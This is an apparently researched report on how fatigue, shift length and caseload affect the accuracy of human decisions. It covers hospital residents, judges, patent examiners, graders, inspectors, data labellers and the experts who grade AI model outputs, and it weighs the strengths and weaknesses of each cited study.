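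As intended, residents slept more on the new schedule of short shifts, 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1, and the share of days on which they slept less than four hours fell from 25% to 9%. But they made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. After adjustment for the hospital and the period, the error rate was 53% higher on the short shifts (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%).

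The most likely reason is workload. The units had to cover the same hours with shorter shifts, and most did not have enough extra residents, so the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. An earlier single-hospital trial by some of the same researchers found 36% more serious errors on the long shifts. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, that trial had kept the residents' workload constant.

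The differences between the six units fit this explanation. Errors rose at the three units where residents already had the most patients and fell at the unit where they had the fewest. But there were only six units, and they differed in other ways too.

Landrigan and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of workload statistically, but the result depended on how they categorized workload. When they entered patients per resident as a continuous number, the short shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. With workload divided into four bands, the apparent cut was 26%, and with three bands the short shifts appeared to raise errors by 32%. The French guidelines *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* report that the schedules did not differ after adjustment for workload, which is a more definite conclusion than these results support. Because schedule and workload changed together in this trial,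 no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects.

Handovers are another possible cause. On the short shifts, every patient passed to a new resident in the evening. On the long shifts, a resident who stayed overnight kept the patients she had looked after that day. Details such as a pending test result can get lost at each handover. The trial can't show how many of the extra errors arose this way.

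Other staff also made more errors, though, so something besides the residents' own state must have changed. Subtracting the residents' errors from the total for each unit leaves about 52 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the old schedule and 84 on the new one, a steeper rise than in the residents' own errors. The trial did not change the schedules of nurses or senior doctors. Perhaps overstretched residents left them more work, or they received worse information because there were more handovers.

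A Canadian trial that assigned intensive-care residents to shifts of 12, 16 or 24 hours found no difference in harm to patients. Studies without randomisation tend to favour shorter shifts. Daitch and colleagues pooled 25 studies of deaths within 30 days and found about 11% lower odds of death after hospitals shortened shifts. In the two randomised trials among them, the risk of death was 2% higher on shorter shifts (95% confidence interval 0% to 5%). Most of the other studies compared years before a reform with years after it, and medicine improves over time whatever the shift rules are. When the reviewers left out studies that spanned more than five years, they no longer found a benefit outside surgery.

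### Two million school tests

Danish schools provide a cleaner comparison than the hospitals because all pupils sit the same national tests, only at different times. They take the tests on computers, and the hour depends on the class timetable and on when the computers are free. In *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (2016), Hans Henrik Sievertsen, Francesca Gino and Marco Piovesan analysed about two million of these tests from four school years.

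For each hour later in the day, scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.0%). A break of 20 to 30 minutes before the test raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation (1.2% to 2.2%), enough to offset about two hours. In the units used for the nurses, these effects are a d of 0.009 per hour and 0.017 per break. At that rate, the decline over six hours would be a d of about 0.05, less the benefit of any breaks. The Swedish nurse study could not have detected an effect that small.

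Because the tests have right answers, the fall in scores is a loss of accuracy rather than a change of standard. Mental work may not be the cause, since pupils tested later have also been awake longer, and during breaks they eat and move about as well as rest. The pupils are also children aged about 8 to 15 who lack the practised routines of a nurse or radiologist, and no patient depends on their answers.

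## What happens when caseloads rise or time per case shrinks

A rested judge with four minutes for a case may decide it worse than a tired judge with twenty. With less time, a judge reads fewer pages and hears fewer witnesses, and so has to rely more on the usual answer or on someone else's judgement. More breaks would not solve this problem and could make it worse. If a parole board with 23 cases a day took an extra 20-minute break and still went home at the same time, each prisoner would lose about 50 seconds of a six-minute hearing.

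The effect of caseload is hard to measure because the kinds of cases usually change when the number does. A court may get busier because a new law creates a new type of case, or because more people bring weak ones, and its rulings would then change even if the judges worked as before. The most useful studies look at events that changed how busy the decision-makers were without changing the cases under study.

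### A flood of immigration appeals

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government decided to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board sped up its work by letting single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons. Tens of thousands of people then appealed to the federal appeals courts. Roughly three-quarters of these appeals went to two courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%.

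*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined what happened to these courts' civil appeals that were unrelated to immigration, such as those over contracts, injuries and copyright. The immigration appeals bypassed the trial courts, so the surge could not have changed how trial judges handled civil cases.

Before the surge in cases, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the trial court's ruling in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about 4 percentage points, an effect size (d) of 0.2 to 0.3. The rate stayed roughly flat in the nine less affected circuits that Huang used for comparison. The fall also appeared in cases between private parties with lawyers, which makes it unlikely that overworked government lawyers caused it.

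An earlier shortage of judges had a similar effect. In 1998 five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant because the Senate had stalled on appointments. The court overturned fewer rulings during the shortage and more again once new judges had filled four of the seats. Politics doesn't easily explain both changes, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

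The main weakness is that the surge in cases hit only two courts. Anything else that changed in both between 2002 and 2005 could have produced the same pattern, and with so few affected courts the usual margins of error are probably too narrow. The staff shortage makes this less of a worry for the Second Circuit, but not for the Ninth.

The study also can't show whether the busy courts made more mistakes. Appeals courts uphold rulings by default, and some of the rulings that the busy courts would otherwise have overturned may have been wrong. But Huang points out that trusting the trial judge can be sensible for an overloaded court, since a rushed reversal may introduce an error instead of correcting one. The records don't identify individual judges, so the change could have come from clerks and staff lawyers who had less time to prepare each case.

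### Fewer cases for Israeli judges

Israel provides a test of the opposite change, a fall in caseloads. In 2012 the courts appointed six registrars, officials with the powers of a judge in small civil cases, to try out evening hearings in two of the country's six court districts. They chose those districts because the main courthouses were in convenient city-centre locations and already had security guards in the evening. The registrars took some of the work, and the civil caseload per judge fell by 12% in one district and 16% in the other.

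*Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared small claims that courts resolved in 2011 and 2014. Small claims suit this comparison because they are fairly alike, the parties normally have no lawyers, and courts assign them to judges more or less at random. The main analysis covered 1,925 cases and excluded those the new registrars decided.

| | Districts with new registrars, 2011 → 2014 | Other districts, 2011 → 2014 |
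|---|---|---|
| Judge rules on the merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
| Judge gives summary judgment | 16% → 8% | 7% → 7% |
| Judge hears a witness | 55% → 67% | 58% → 56% |
| Average length of ruling | 1.4 → 2.5 pages | 1.6 → 1.5 pages |
| Plaintiff wins everything claimed | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Average share of claim recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

The judges seem to have used the extra time to look at each case more carefully, and they did not finish cases noticeably faster. *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel* had found that when courts appointed more judges, each judge completed fewer cases and the total stayed the same. Engel and Weinshall's results suggest that judges with fewer cases spend at least some of the extra time considering their rulings more carefully, though part of the explanation may be that they relax when they have less to do.

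The effects are surprisingly large. A caseload cut of 12% to 16% gives a judge who works the same hours about 14% to 19% more time per case, yet the share of plaintiffs who won everything almost tripled (d of about 0.7). Engel and Weinshall suggest that the judges may have been so short of time that even a small reduction in caseload had a large effect. Something else may instead have changed in the two districts. The study compares cases handled by the same judge, which removes lasting differences between judges but not the effects of a district-wide change. The increase in witness hearings also didn't hold up in every version of the analysis.

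Nobody checked which outcomes were right, so it is also unclear whether the plaintiffs deserved to win more. Plaintiffs have to prove their claims, so a judge with time to hear the evidence may find more claims proven. An overworked judge may also prefer to leave things as they are. But the share of plaintiffs who won at least something did not clearly change, so the extra time seems mostly to have replaced partial awards and settlements with full victories.

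A later study of the same caseload cut, *Judging Fast or Slow*, found that outcomes improved most for women and Arab plaintiffs. One possible explanation is that hurried judges rely more on stereotypes, which would make their decisions worse even if their rulings were no stricter overall. The study also discusses other explanations, such as differences in which plaintiffs agree to settle.

### Refugee judges in busy months

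Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a way to measure whether busy judges become less consistent, which overall rates like these can't show. The study uses the Federal Court of Canada, which reviews refused refugee claims. One judge first reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. About 14% of claimants get a full hearing, usually before a different judge, and about 6% of all claimants eventually succeed. The court assigns judges almost at random at both stages.

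In Norris's model, the first judge lets a case through if

r > γ + ε

Here r is the strength of the case, γ is the judge's threshold, and ε is an error that varies from case to case with standard deviation σ. A larger σ lowers the judge's effective sensitivity, as a randomly varying threshold does in signal detection theory. Two judges may both let 14% of cases through, one picking the strongest cases and the other picking almost at random. Norris tells them apart by how often the claimants they chose win at the full hearing, since those chosen by the more consistent judge should win more often.

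The judges were quite inconsistent. For the typical judge, errors varied slightly more than the strength of the cases did (their standard deviation was 1.08 times as large). On average, if one judge approved a claimant, another judge with the same approval rate would have rejected that claimant 58% of the time.

Norris then compared each judge's consistency in busier and quieter months. When the number of refugee cases rose by 10%, consistency fell by about 2%. At that rate, a judge with twice as many cases would make errors about 15% larger. The effect appeared only among judges with less than five years' experience, but the difference between them and more experienced judges could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

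Experience had a much larger effect, with σ falling by about 60% after a judge's first year. Workload therefore seems a fairly minor cause of inconsistency in this court. But Norris could not count the judges' other cases, which make up about 30% of their work. Judges with many refugee cases may have had fewer others, so the estimate of workload's effect could be too low. The estimate is also less secure than the Israeli and American results in one respect, because no outside event made some months busier than others.

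### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Courts that get more cases may also keep their judges working longer, so a heavier caseload can cause both haste and tiredness. Patent examination separates the two better. The US Patent Office gives its examiners a set amount of time for each application. When it promotes them, it reduces that time but doesn't require them to work a longer day.

Frakes and Wasserman explain that the patent office presumes an application meets the requirements unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including time spent searching for earlier inventions that would show the idea isn't new. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one has to grant the patent.

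*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After promotions that reduced the time they had for each application, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The estimated difference in grant rates between the lowest and highest examiner grades was less than 20 percentage points.

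Examiners also gain experience as they rise through the grades, and earlier research had found that experienced examiners grant more patents. Frakes and Wasserman therefore adjusted for years of experience, as well as for the type of technology and the year. That leaves differences between grades as the main explanation, though a promotion may change more than the time per case. For example, senior examiners may have less supervision.

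According to Norris, Frakes and Wasserman measured the quality of the extra patents independently by looking at how patent offices outside the United States had ruled on the same inventions. They concluded that the extra patents were of below-average quality.

This could happen if examiners had simply become more willing to approve applications, because the extra approvals would then be borderline cases. So the result doesn't show that hurried examiners get worse at telling valid applications from invalid ones. It does suggest that examiners with too little time grant some patents that a fuller search would have stopped, and an invalid patent can keep competitors out of a market.

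### Short visits to the doctor

The evidence from clinics is harder to interpret. Shorter visits are linked to inappropriate antibiotic prescribing, but this may be because agreeing to a prescription shortens the visit. Patients with complicated problems also need longer visits and different drugs.

A colleague's unexpected absence provides better evidence than visit length because it gives the remaining doctors more work for a reason unrelated to their own patients. Researchers still have to separate the doctors' usual patients from the absent colleague's patients, whom the doctors may not know.

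### Time per case compared with time on task

The table shows the effects of caseload alongside some of the effects of long sessions and working days. All the figures use the same standardised measure, but they come from different jobs and very different changes in working conditions, so only large differences between them mean much.

| What changed | Decision | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload up by more than 40% | American appeals courts overturn fewer civil rulings | 0.2 to 0.3 |
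| Caseload down by 12% to 16% | Israeli plaintiffs win small claims in full more often | 0.7 |
| Tenth place in the queue instead of first | Israeli judges grant parole less often | 0.27 |
| Three hours later in the morning | American judges release fewer defendants | 0.14 |
| End of the clinic day instead of the start | American doctors prescribe more antibiotics | 0.18 |
| End of the shift instead of the start | Swedish nurses rate calls as more urgent | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |

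The appeals-court effect is about as large as the parole effect that Meier and colleagues found in their newer files. But a 40% rise in caseload that lasts for years is a much bigger change than working through a morning. The Israeli small-claims effect is the largest in the table, so it needs confirming elsewhere.

The evidence that time per case affects decisions is somewhat stronger than the evidence for time on task. The surge in American cases and the Israeli appointments had causes unrelated to the cases under study, whereas in many studies of long sessions, the later cases may have differed from the earlier ones. The direction of the effects is also easier to predict, because the rules set a default. Appeals courts normally uphold rulings, plaintiffs have to prove their claims, and patent examiners have to justify a refusal. In each setting, people with less time chose the default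 more often. Researchers on decision fatigue have often had to work out the default after seeing the results.

However, the best individual studies are about time on task, and no caseload study is as well designed as the Swedish nurse study or the English mammogram trial. Those two found small effects or none, so haste may appear to matter more than fatigue partly because researchers have tested fatigue more strictly. The effects of caseload might shrink too if researchers tested them as strictly.

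Little direct evidence shows whether haste or tiredness does more harm to accuracy. The records of radiologists' errors can't separate their effects. The American trial in which better-rested residents had more patients and made more serious errors comes closer to doing so. Even allowing for the extra handovers, it suggests that reducing tiredness may do harm if it leaves less time for each case.

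## Long sessions of scoring, inspecting and labelling

Examiners, inspectors and data labellers judge item after item against a written standard, often for hours. A testing company can check its raters' accuracy by mixing in answers whose correct score it already knows. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) used this method with 72 people who scored recordings from the speaking section of the TOEFL iBT, a test for students and others who need to prove their level of English.

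The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks. Of these, 5,446 already had a "true" score, which the researchers used to judge accuracy. The raters worked under four schedules that differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (time without a break).

Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more productive, more accurate and more consistent. Accuracy and consistency were highest in a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

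Haste doesn't easily explain this result, because raters who lost accuracy by rushing should have been more productive, not less. The result is also a loss of accuracy, not just a shift in marks. But an average for a whole schedule can't show when accuracy began to fall, or whether longer breaks would have kept it up on the longer shifts.

### Thirty million university grades

Most graders aren't checked with planted answers. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) examines whether coursework at a large American public university got lower marks when graders reached it later. The university uses Canvas, a program for submitting and grading assignments.

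The table shows how many standard deviations marks differed from those for the first ten pieces of work in a grader's queue. The estimates allow for the student's background and other grades, the class size and the grader. The first column of results covers about 4.4 million submissions and the second about 800,000.

| Place in the queue | All assignments | Assignments graded in no particular surname order |
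|---|---|---|
| 11th to 20th | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 21st to 30th | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 31st to 40th | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| 41st to 50th | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 51st to 60th | −0.21 | −0.26 |

The drop by the end of a long queue is about as large as the difference in parole decisions between first and tenth place in the newer Israeli files. But graders may reach weaker work later, for example because students who hand in work late tend to be graded late. When Pei and colleagues left out the last tenth of submissions, the largest drop shrank from 0.21 to 0.18. The second column doesn't solve the problem, because graders chose the order themselves and may have left confusing answers until the end.

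Alphabetical order is a better test. Canvas lists students by surname unless the grader changes the setting, and graders followed that order in more than 40% of cases. In those assignments, students whose surnames begin with A were graded eighth on average, and those with Z fortieth. If graders get stricter as they go, students late in the alphabet should get lower grades when grading is alphabetical than when it follows some other order. Comparing the same groups of surnames under different orders removes any lasting difference in ability between them.

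Students with surnames from A to E did gain from alphabetical grading, by 0.016 standard deviations, and students from U to Z lost 0.017. When graders worked backwards from Z to A, the advantage switched to the end of the alphabet. This reversal is good evidence that the order of grading affects marks. (The paper's text gives effects of about 0.15, ten times as large as the figures in its own regression results and graphs.)

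The surname gap of 0.033 is smaller than you would expect from the table. Across all assignments, the A to E group averaged about 11th place and the U to Z group about 21st, judging from each group's share of each part of the queue. At the rates in the table, that difference alone should produce a gap of 0.04 to 0.05, and the groups must be further apart in assignments graded alphabetically. So part of the fall in the table is probably due to weaker work arriving later, with the effect of order itself smaller than the full fall.

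It is also unclear whether the later marks were worse. Pei and colleagues found that students graded 51st to 60th were 0.3 percentage points more likely to request a regrade than those graded in the first ten, after adjusting for their marks. They take this as a sign of declining quality. However, they defined a student's place in the queue by the last time the grader changed the mark. A student whose mark changes after a regrade request therefore moves to the back of the queue in the data, which would link late places with requests even if graders never tired. The alphabetical comparison avoids most of this problem. In that comparison, students from U to Z did not clearly request more regrades, though students from A to E requested slightly fewer.

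Later comments were more negative and less polite, even for work with the same mark. Fatigue or irritability could explain this, but graders may also become stricter because they have learned the common mistakes or because a few excellent answers have raised their expectations. Pei and colleagues lean towards fatigue but say that identifying the cause would take laboratory experiments.

A much smaller study, Mahshanian and Shahnazari's *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (2020), found drift in the opposite direction. Four experienced English teachers in Iran scored and commented on the same 28 student essays in a three-hour session. Two teachers started with the first essay and two with the last, so differences between the essays should largely cancel out. The teachers gave higher scores to the last 12 essays they read than to the first 16, and they gave the last four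 the highest scores and the fewest comments.

Four teachers are too few to settle which way raters drift, but declining attention could explain both results. A teacher who takes off marks for each fault will give higher marks when they overlook faults, while a grader who awards marks for each good point will give lower marks when they overlook good points. If so, researchers need to know how the marking scheme works to predict the direction of the drift.

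Some raters may not drift at all. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe a 2011 study by Drave in which three raters scored essays on a screen for four hours. The raters said they were tired, but their scores showed no sign of fatigue.

### Food inspectors near the end of the day

Restaurant inspectors record faults, so they should record fewer as their attention declines. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, tested this with 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors had limited freedom in ordering their visits. They were supposed to go first to restaurants due for inspection and to group visits by location.

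Food safety inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* gives an estimate of a 3.2% drop in citations with each further inspection. The average inspection finds 2.4 violations, so that is about one missed violation in every 13 inspections. By the fourth visit, the total drop would be about 9%.

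Inspectors also cited about 5.1% fewer violations when a visit was likely to make them late going home, according to The Counter. Ibanez and Toffel identified these visits by adding the length of the restaurant's previous inspection to the starting time and checking whether the result fell after the inspector's usual finishing time. An inspector in that position has a reason to hurry even after an easy day. The study estimated this effect separately from that of earlier work, so it distinguishes the two better than most field research does.

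Apart from tiredness and time of day, inspectors were also influenced by the restaurant they had just visited. They cited more violations if it had been bad, especially if it had got worse since its own last inspection. That visit may have changed what they expected to find, or just put them in a bad mood.

According to *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, inspectors would report 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effect of having just inspected a bad restaurant doubled. Because the figure combines both changes, it isn't an estimate of how many violations inspectors miss because of fatigue.

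Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors cite only real violations, because they need evidence for each one. If that is right, fewer citations mean that more violations went uncited, and the later inspections were less accurate. But with almost no false alarms, one can't tell from the data whether inspectors noticed less or became more willing to let things pass. An inspector's working day also differs from a long grading session, because an average inspection takes about an hour, and on 82% of the days in the sample the inspector made three visits or fewer.

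### Labelling tweets and chatbot conversations

Data labelling involves far more decisions per hour. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues published the timestamps of every label in a project on Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (May 2026). Three students, all native speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round of 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500.

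The researchers had no correct answers, so they measured agreement, using a version of a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of pairs of labels that match, and k is the number of possible labels. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by picking labels at random. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means two annotators gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

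Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for annotators who were labelling without paying attention, by counting how many times in a row each one used the same label. For example, the sequence neutral, neutral, negative, neutral, neutral, neutral has runs of two, one and three, so the mean run length is two. The mean rose from 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two of the three annotators and weak for the other.

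Longer runs need not mean less thought. If someone labels tweets in random order and considers each one separately, the expected mean run length is

1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label and Σ means the sum over all labels. With the shares in the finished dataset (about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive), that comes to about 1.6. If an annotator started to call 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, it would rise to 1.85. A change of standard, or a batch with more neutral tweets, could therefore produce the longer runs. Most of the disagreements were in fact between negative and neutral.

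Faster labelling doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, which looks more like practice than carelessness. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

Agreement depended most on how close together in time the three annotators had labelled a tweet.

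| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases in the same way. But a kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task in which, by their own account, the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous. The students may also have sat together and talked about the tweets, although they were meant to work independently. If so, the early agreement would overstate the quality of the early labels, and part of the later fall in agreement would only show that the students had stopped conferring.

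The timing is also confounded with everything else that changed. In the early batches, the annotators labelled each tweet at almost the same time, while in the seventh batch an average of more than 20 days passed between a tweet's first and last label. Agreement fell most in the fifth batch, when the students had tests and deadlines. With three annotators, one person losing interest affects two of the three pairs, so the study can't show how annotators in general behave.

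A claim that annotators tire after an hour has even less evidence to support it. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, tested a labelling program on ten employees of a technology company. They write in their conclusion that annotators began "showing signs of fatigue after an hour", but they report no measure of fatigue over time. Each participant labelled chatbot conversations for only two 25-minute periods, and all ten completed more labels in the second.

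*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of labelling, found no decline in quality. It analysed nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Individual workers' quality stayed very stable over weeks and months, and their first five tasks were enough to predict it.

In an experiment, Hata and colleagues also varied the quality required for work to be accepted. Good workers carried on as before, and those below the standard tended to leave. This suggests that people who do a task for months are mostly those who suit it. They can also stop whenever they are tired, unlike an examiner in the fifth hour of a shift. The study is therefore good evidence against a slow loss of quality among workers who choose their own hours, but weaker evidence about long compulsory sessions.

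### Fatigue, practice, boredom and a changing standard

Practice can hide fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three studies in which workers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), speaking-test raters' agreement with reference scores also kept rising with experience after their training had ended.

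If practice raises accuracy by as much as fatigue lowers it, accuracy stays flat all day. The effect of fatigue should be visible the next morning, because a night's sleep removes the fatigue but leaves most of the benefit of practice. A rater who starts the second day more accurate than they finished the first was probably tired, while a rater whose accuracy is unchanged either had not tired or had not recovered.

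Boredom is hard to separate from fatigue, and the two are closely related in the opportunity-cost theory of effort. Timing helps a little in telling them apart. The Setswana annotators had nights and whole days off between sessions, so tiredness from labelling probably doesn't explain why agreement fell over two months. Boredom or the pull of other work could last that long. Offering a bonus wouldn't distinguish boredom from fatigue, because rewards can help both bored and tired people.

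Planted answers with known scores are the best way to detect a changing standard. For a set of such answers,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose one rater scores every answer exactly half a point too low, and another is right on average but makes errors with a standard deviation of half a point. Both have an average squared error of 0.25. Adding half a point to every score would correct the first rater, who has a strict standard, but no such correction would help with the second, who is inconsistent.

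A rater whose standard drifts during a session is strict with some people and not with others, so a single correction for the whole day won't work. If answers with known scores are planted throughout the session, the average error in each hour shows the drift, and the variance of the errors shows any loss of consistency. Shuffling the order separately for each rater stops the same people from always coming last, as students with late surnames did on Canvas. This spreads the effects of drift more fairly but doesn't reduce the drift itself.

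### Legal limits on screening work

Some jobs have limits on how much a person may screen, usually because a miss can be fatal. In the United States, cytology screeners examine cells under a microscope for signs of cancer, most often in cervical smears. Federal rules under a 1988 law allow each screener at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which is an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.

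Under the rules, 100 slides is an absolute maximum, not a target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on checks of that person's work, and review it at least every six months. These checks account for individual differences better than a single limit for everyone, if they include enough slides to reveal misses.

Congress passed the law after *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 1987 that some laboratories rushed screeners through far more slides than they could examine properly, and missed cancers. The cap was a response to this scandal, not to an experiment showing that accuracy fell after the hundredth slide. Later evidence suggests that the cap may be too high for some work. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology reviewed research on computer-assisted screening and concluded that the workloads then allowed could reduce detection.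 It recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per screener per day.

European rules for airport baggage limit how long screeners view images without a break, rather than how many bags they check. When cabin bags arrive without a pause, someone checking their X-ray images should normally stop after 20 minutes and not look at images for at least ten. The rule follows the reasoning of laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, which can set in within half an hour.

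*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month test of the 20-minute limit at an international airport. In the test, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. When the flow of bags was light or average, the screeners on long sessions detected about the same share of threats throughout. When it was heavy, they sped up, and the share they detected fell as the session went on. The researchers suggest that regulators consider raising the limit to 30 or 40 minutes. Their results also suggest that a safe session length depends on how fast the bags arrive, which a fixed time limit does not account for.

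## Expert grading shifts in AI training

AI companies pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to judge what their models produce. Some of these judgements become benchmark scores, and others help train the models. In a common training method, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the experts' preferences, then adjust the AI so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The work resembles scoring speaking tests or labelling tweets, but a single judgement can take far longer.

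### What the experts grade

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test built from professional tasks in 44 occupations. A grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and any reference files, ranks two or more finished pieces of work, and gives detailed reasons for the ranking. The work is unlabeled, though graders may sometimes have guessed from its style which model produced it. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task, according to OpenAI's monitoring software.

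The main results compare seven models with human professionals on 220 tasks. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At about an hour per comparison, grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

HealthBench, another OpenAI test, relies on doctors to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors, an average of about 330 each, but doesn't give the time per judgement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, allotted 30 minutes for one doctor to prepare each case and 15 minutes for each of two others to review it.

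Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that people rating answers from Bard, Google's early chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes for each one.

In six hours, a grader could do about three new GDPval comparisons, 24 reviews at the Japanese pace or 120 three-minute ratings. Only the reviews and ratings are much like the work of a telephone nurse or a mammogram reader. A GDPval grader's day is closer to a patent examiner's, and a theory in which each decision adds to fatigue applies little to someone who makes three decisions. The six-hour glutamate study is more relevant because it found that hard mental work made people prefer easier options, which for a GDPval grader might mean skimming the last reference file.

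### Hours, quotas and pay

Public information about graders' hours is patchy and comes mostly from journalists and job sites. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or three hours' pay at $45 an hour, the minimum rate in one advertisement for such work. The average contractor therefore probably works part-time. But recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

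Averages can hide very long days. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网, follows a writer identified as Katya. Her first Mercor project stopped without warning two days after she joined. She accepted another offer that came on a Sunday evening. The introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she graded chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

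Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an article from The Verge and New York Magazine in which workers learn at 7 p.m. that tasks are coming. One worker asks whether there will be time to sleep, and the workers exchange tips on staying awake. Both accounts seem to come from the same reporting, so they show that such nights happen but not how often.

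They also suggest a reason for long sessions. Someone who can't count on work tomorrow has good reason to keep going tonight, however tired they are. The Mechanical Turk workers whose labels stayed reliable for months could quit when they liked, but a grader in Katya's position may not feel free to stop.

According to the jobs site Built In, Mercor limits its contractors to 40 hours a week unless a project lead approves more. That limit permits three 13-hour days and doesn't count hours worked at other jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some people add AI training to full-time work. A lawyer who starts grading at seven in the evening may already have worked nine hours that day.

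*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes "super raters" at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. Most have a master's degree or a doctorate and earn $20 an hour or more. The company laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and managers then told at least one team that its workload would rise. Content moderators there must maintain 97% accuracy and may ask each other only a limited number of questions.

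A limit on hours may have nothing to do with fatigue. KQED reports that Appen, another company that supplied raters to Google, capped their work at 29 hours a week, which left them ineligible for health care and sick leave.

### Reported tiredness and measured accuracy

The best-known survey of people who supervise AI is *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group. It covers 1,488 American workers at large companies. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

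The CHRO Association, a body for heads of personnel, calls oversight the most taxing way of working with AI. Workers who did a lot of it reported up to 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rocking Robots, a technology site, reports that people with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue.

These answers are good evidence that people find close supervision of AI tiring, but weak evidence that tiredness worsens their judgment, because the workers reported their own errors. A demanding job can also cause both exhaustion and mistakes, and correcting mistakes is tiring. Self-reported tiredness can mislead too, since it did not distinguish the two groups in the glutamate study. Finally, directing several AI agents in the middle of other work is a different job from ranking two documents.

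None of these sources measures how accurate expert graders are in each hour of a shift. The closest studies compared whole schedules for speaking-test raters and tracked agreement among three students over two months. Another study may have measured this, and companies that sell expert grading may have unpublished figures. OpenAI's software timed the GDPval graders, so some of the raw data probably exists.

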